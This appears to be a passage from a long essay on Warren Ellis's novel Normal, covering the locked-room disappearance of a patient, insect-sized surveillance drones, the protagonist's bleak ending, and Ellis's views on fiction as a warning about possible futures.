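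The evidence on causes is thinner still. Personality probably plays some part, since the Chilean researchers who were more anxious in general also tended to be more anxious about the climate. The correlation was 0.47, so the two measures share about a fifth of their variation. Exposure to frightening material can't be the only cause either. In *Eco-Anxiety in Higher Education Professionals*, a survey of 556 people in a much broader group, 67% said climate change made them feel helpless, even though they didn't work as futurists.

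Lela's explanation, that she can see the problem and can't do anything about it, has some support. The higher-education survey linked distress to a belief that governments and institutions were responding badly. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez (2026) discussed a survey of about 80 people working on animal welfare, threats to human survival and similar causes, some of whom said their anxiety had eased once they began concrete work. That is encouraging for people about to start, but Lela had already done six months of concrete work in the sewers of five cities, and handing over the results made her feel useless.

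## The vanished patient, the drones and the limits of prediction

The morning after he arrives at Normal Head, Adam wakes up screaming as orderlies break down the door of the next room. He creeps into the corridor and looks in. Mr. Mansfield, the silent forecaster in the black coat, has gone, and there is a writhing heap of insects on his bed.

According to Publishers Weekly, the door was locked and the windows were sealed, and the surveillance tapes don't show Mansfield leaving or anyone taking him away. The bedrooms have no cameras, so there is no footage from inside his room.

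In a passage that Alexander quotes in *The Man Who Wasn’t There*, the first theory is that Mansfield collected the insects in the woods and left them behind as "some kind of arcane insult". This would have kept him busy. Publishers Weekly puts the heap at a couple of hundred pounds. If an average insect weighs a tenth of a gram, that comes to about 900,000 insects, and Mansfield had been at Normal Head for only a few days. Working twelve hours a day for three days, he would have had to catch seven every second. (BookPage has only "hundreds" of insects, which at that weight would each be about as heavy as a hamster.)

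The two hundred pounds of insects weigh about as much as a large man, and reviewers disagree about what happened to the missing patient. Kirkus Reviews says he disappears under the insects, BookPage calls it a murder, and a Goodreads reader writes that he turns into spiders, beetles and centipedes.

The hospital goes into lockdown and cuts its internet connections. Everyone is a suspect, but Adam is the main one because he is new. Rumours spread that government investigators are coming, which is bad news for patients who fell ill from surveillance. Adam skips his medication and starts asking questions, although the situation has "a little bit of a Windhoek vibe for him". He forms an alliance that includes Lela and an economist who has also had a breakdown. According to Boing Boing's summary, the two camps must unite against a common enemy.

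### A bug full of electronics

Adam is sitting outside when he crushes a bug that has been annoying him and finds that it is full of very sophisticated electronics. Futurists from both camps then decide that they must hunt down and destroy any other surveillance insects. Dead Trees Review's *Normal, Warren Ellis, Farrar Straus & Giroux, 2016* (2017), a blog review, describes the discovery and reveals more of the solution than the newspapers and trade magazines did.

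The discovery explains how somebody could spy on a hospital whose own cameras have no connection to the outside, but not how a man got out of a sealed room. The blogger doesn't say what became of Mansfield, and readers on Goodreads disagree about whether Ellis does. One complains that the disappearance is "just a thing that happens" and that Ellis never resolves it, while another found the solution "more than satisfactory". They may have had different mysteries in mind, since a reader can learn who was watching Normal Head and still wonder where Mansfield went.

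Another blog review, Lowell Thompson Remembers' *Normal (2016) by Warren Ellis* (2018), traces the locked-room mystery to "whatever drove Dearden over the edge". This connects it to what happened to him in Windhoek.

### What Adam saw

Ellis hints at Windhoek from the first chapter. On the drive to the hospital, Adam keeps quiet partly because "all communication since Windhoek seemed fraught with danger". He has just been laughing at a mountain for being unrealistic, so his caution sounds like another symptom, though by the end of the novel it seems more like good sense.

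Dead Trees Review describes the novel's world as heading for total surveillance of speech and handwriting as well as electronic messages. It also describes a new kind of very small drone that can drop a tiny explosive on specific people in a political riot. The reviewer doesn't place this riot in Windhoek, but such an attack would explain Adam's terror. Alexander says only that Adam saw something there that he shouldn't have. If Osborne is right that Adam developed drones himself, seeing such an attack would have been even worse for him.

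Surveillance makes the killing possible. To kill chosen people in a crowd, an attacker has to know beforehand who they are and what they have been saying, and then find them among thousands of others. A riot would also give the attacker cover, because people already expect casualties.

Parts of this machine existed before the novel did. By 2013 British soldiers in Afghanistan were flying the Black Hornet, a camera-carrying helicopter about ten centimetres long. In the same year engineers at Harvard reported controlled flight by RoboBee, a robot with a three-centimetre wingspan that drew its power through a wire. Neither could have done what Ellis's microdrones do, because the Black Hornet was far too big to pass for a fly and RoboBee couldn't leave its cable. Fitting a power supply, sensors, a radio and an explosive into an insect-sized robot is much harder than making it fly. Lowell Thompson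 Remembers suggests that governments and companies may already have such drones in place, but offers no evidence.

### The ending and the missing week

According to a Goodreads reader who reviewed the book in July 2023, it ends with Adam concluding that the only rational response to the world he has described is to kill himself, and applying all his training to finding a way to die with his privacy intact. This account fits what professional reviewers hint at. The Kirkus critic mentions an epiphany that will frighten anybody who thinks about it, and Alexander says Adam's investigation is good for Normal Head "if not necessarily our narrator".

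Ellis foreshadows Mansfield's disappearance early. On the drive through Oregon, Adam remembers the friend who killed himself and was never found, and whose note began "You won't find me." The founder of the town under the hospital also vanished after running into the forest. In a world of total surveillance, Adam badly wants to be impossible to find.

Ellis was much more cheerful about this in 2014. Talking to Nova in *Futures?*, he cited phone maps as a miracle that people had stopped noticing, because a fairly privileged person in the West "will never be lost again". In the novel, Adam can't bear that same fact.

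Ellis doesn't share Adam's conclusion. In her interview with him, three days after the final instalment came out, Beukes asked whether privacy was completely dead, and he said he didn't think so. He thought people had lost freedoms they had never had words for, such as not having their personal details spread around the world after a bad breakup. But his daughter's generation deleted its texts and left no trails, which gave him hope that everyone else could adapt. Adam reaches his conclusion while seriously ill, and it is a poor guide to what a healthy person should do about surveillance.

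Critics also objected to how Ellis reaches the ending. Osborne complained in World Literature Today that the novel "drops off at the climax and picks back up a week later", and that Ellis then hastily fills in what happened. The reader who described Adam's decision called the explanation "a giant info dump". Others thought the ending rushed, but Snellgrove called it "brilliant" and "conspiratorial", and thought it made a risky book succeed.

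Leaving out the climax can be defended. If *Normal* is the act that techno-thrillers omit, as Ellis suggested, a big fight against the drones would have turned it back into a thriller. But a locked-room mystery depends on giving readers a fair chance to work out the answer before the detective explains it. *Normal* gives its explanation all at once, a week late, so readers can only take Adam's word for it.

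### Bugs and bugging

Beukes thought the heap of insects came from *Dracula*, in which an asylum patient called Renfield eats flies and spiders and serves the vampire. Mansfield's name also sounds like Renfield's. Ellis said he hadn't noticed the connection until he reread the draft, when it was obvious. He had written that part quickly and picked the name arbitrarily. The only thing he was fairly sure he had intended was a terrible joke that Clough makes at the chapter break.

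Ellis first explained all the insects with a pun, "Bugs and bugging", and the creature Adam crushes is both kinds of bug. He also had in mind what he called a "shadow biology", the living things inside people and around their feet that exert "weird controls and pressures" on them.

The third instalment contains the clearest example, a parasite that takes over an ant. Beukes identifies it as cordyceps, a group of fungi. In the best-known case, an infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, clamps its jaws on a leaf and dies there. The fungus then grows out of the ant's head and scatters spores on the ants below, so the climb benefits only the fungus.

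Bulat has a friendlier version of this arrangement with her gut. "The gut records," Ellis writes in a passage that Manaugh quotes in his interview. "The gut knows." That could also describe a listening device, and this likeness connects the bacteria in the gut to the microdrones in the trees. Both are too small for people to notice, and both may affect what people do. Ellis made the comparison himself when he told Beukes that we can't "ever quite see all the things that are seeing us".

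The comparison has limits, because a fungus physically controls an ant without needing any information about it. Surveillance collects a lot of information about people but can influence them only through their belief that they may be watched. Someone who suspects that a device is listening will speak more carefully or stop speaking, whether or not the device is there. Adam was already behaving this way in the car.

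Manaugh wondered whether people exaggerate these hidden influences to excuse their own decisions. Ellis half agreed, saying that "agency doesn't change, only the things we layer on top of it". People once blamed demons and now use scientific terms, sometimes backed by great science, but he thought these explanations still contained a lot of metaphor. He said he was no scientist and was mainly interested in the ghost stories. His answer is sensible for gut bacteria but helps Adam less, because the thing Adam crushed contained a circuit board, so somebody must have built it.

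### Fiction as a weather station

Ellis set out his view of prediction most fully in the *New Scientist* talk where he read Lela's speech. He attacked the idea of Time's Arrow, in which the world travels in a straight line towards a single future. He thought people liked it because it "makes passengers of us". If the future is coming anyway, nobody has to do anything about it. Adam is a passenger in this sense at the end of the novel, and so is Lela when she says that none of them can do anything.

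He offered the weather as an alternative, saying that the mobile phone had arrived like the Great Storm of 1987. Everyone could see it in the distance, along with a dozen other possibilities, but nobody knew that it would "hit hard enough to change the shape of the world". He thought science fiction had missed it completely. That is a little harsh, since the crew of *Star Trek* carried pocket communicators in 1966. But the show's writers didn't foresee people looking at such devices all day.

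Ellis concluded that a writer should take a long look at the present and then imagine "storms from the prevailing conditions". His example was *Brave New World*. Some people on the British left, including H. G. Wells, had been interested in eugenics, and Aldous Huxley wanted to tease Wells. He worked out what a society built on eugenics might be like and gave readers a list of things to worry about before they went any further. The book can be useful even if no such society ever appears. Ellis attributed writers' correct predictions to accident, and said his own accidental prediction was probably Donald Trump.

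He had held this view for some time. He told Nova that science fiction was for "lab-testing the potential pressures of all possible futures", and he told Penny in her interview that fiction was an early warning station for bad weather.

### The charge of soothsaying

The *Los Angeles Times* critic who saw no real difference between the two camps also accused the novel of practising the soothsaying it mocks. The charge is understandable, because Lela presents the drowning of New York as a certainty when she describes old people floating face down in sewage and says, "That's the future."

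Part of the answer is that Lela is in a hospital, and Ellis makes certainty about the future look like an illness. His patients are also certain of different futures. One Goodreads reader lists storms that overwhelm city water systems, global financial ruin, a return to feudal monarchy, and a collapse caused by artificial intelligence. Ellis said fiction should test several possibilities at once, and the novel seems to do that.

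All of these possibilities are disasters, however. The planner with the sea wall had a scenario in which little happens for forty years, but nobody at Normal Head seems to have broken down over such a scenario.

Real weather forecasters also work with many possible futures. They run a computer model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions, and if 15 runs out of 50 produce a storm, they may put the chance of one at about 30%. Novelists can't estimate probabilities this way, because they leave out the futures in which nothing goes wrong. They also influence one another, so a future isn't twice as likely because two of them imagine it. Bryan Alexander, a futurist who reviewed *Normal* on Goodreads, traced Lela's vision to a line by the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling about old people in big cities, "afraid of the sky".

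This matters because some readers have taken the novel as fact rather than as a set of possibilities. Snellgrove writes that readers learn "the tragic fate of our world" from the patients' conversations. The reviewer at Lowell Thompson Remembers came away believing that water and waste will destroy New York if a hurricane above Category 1 ever hits the city, and added, "And it will." Ellis rightly told Freeman in their interview that he can't control how people read him. He also said that he liked not having a map of the future, and that he wasn't "ready to call the end of the world just yet".

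The ending is harder to defend. Through most of the book, a reader can treat the patients' fears as symptoms. Then Adam opens up a bug and finds that the most frightened people in the building were right about surveillance. Ellis has now chosen one of the several futures the book presents, and Adam explains it at length and decides that there is no way to live in it. Ellis told Beukes that he thought there were ways and had seen teenagers using them, but the reviewers don't describe anyone at Normal Head who could have told Adam this.
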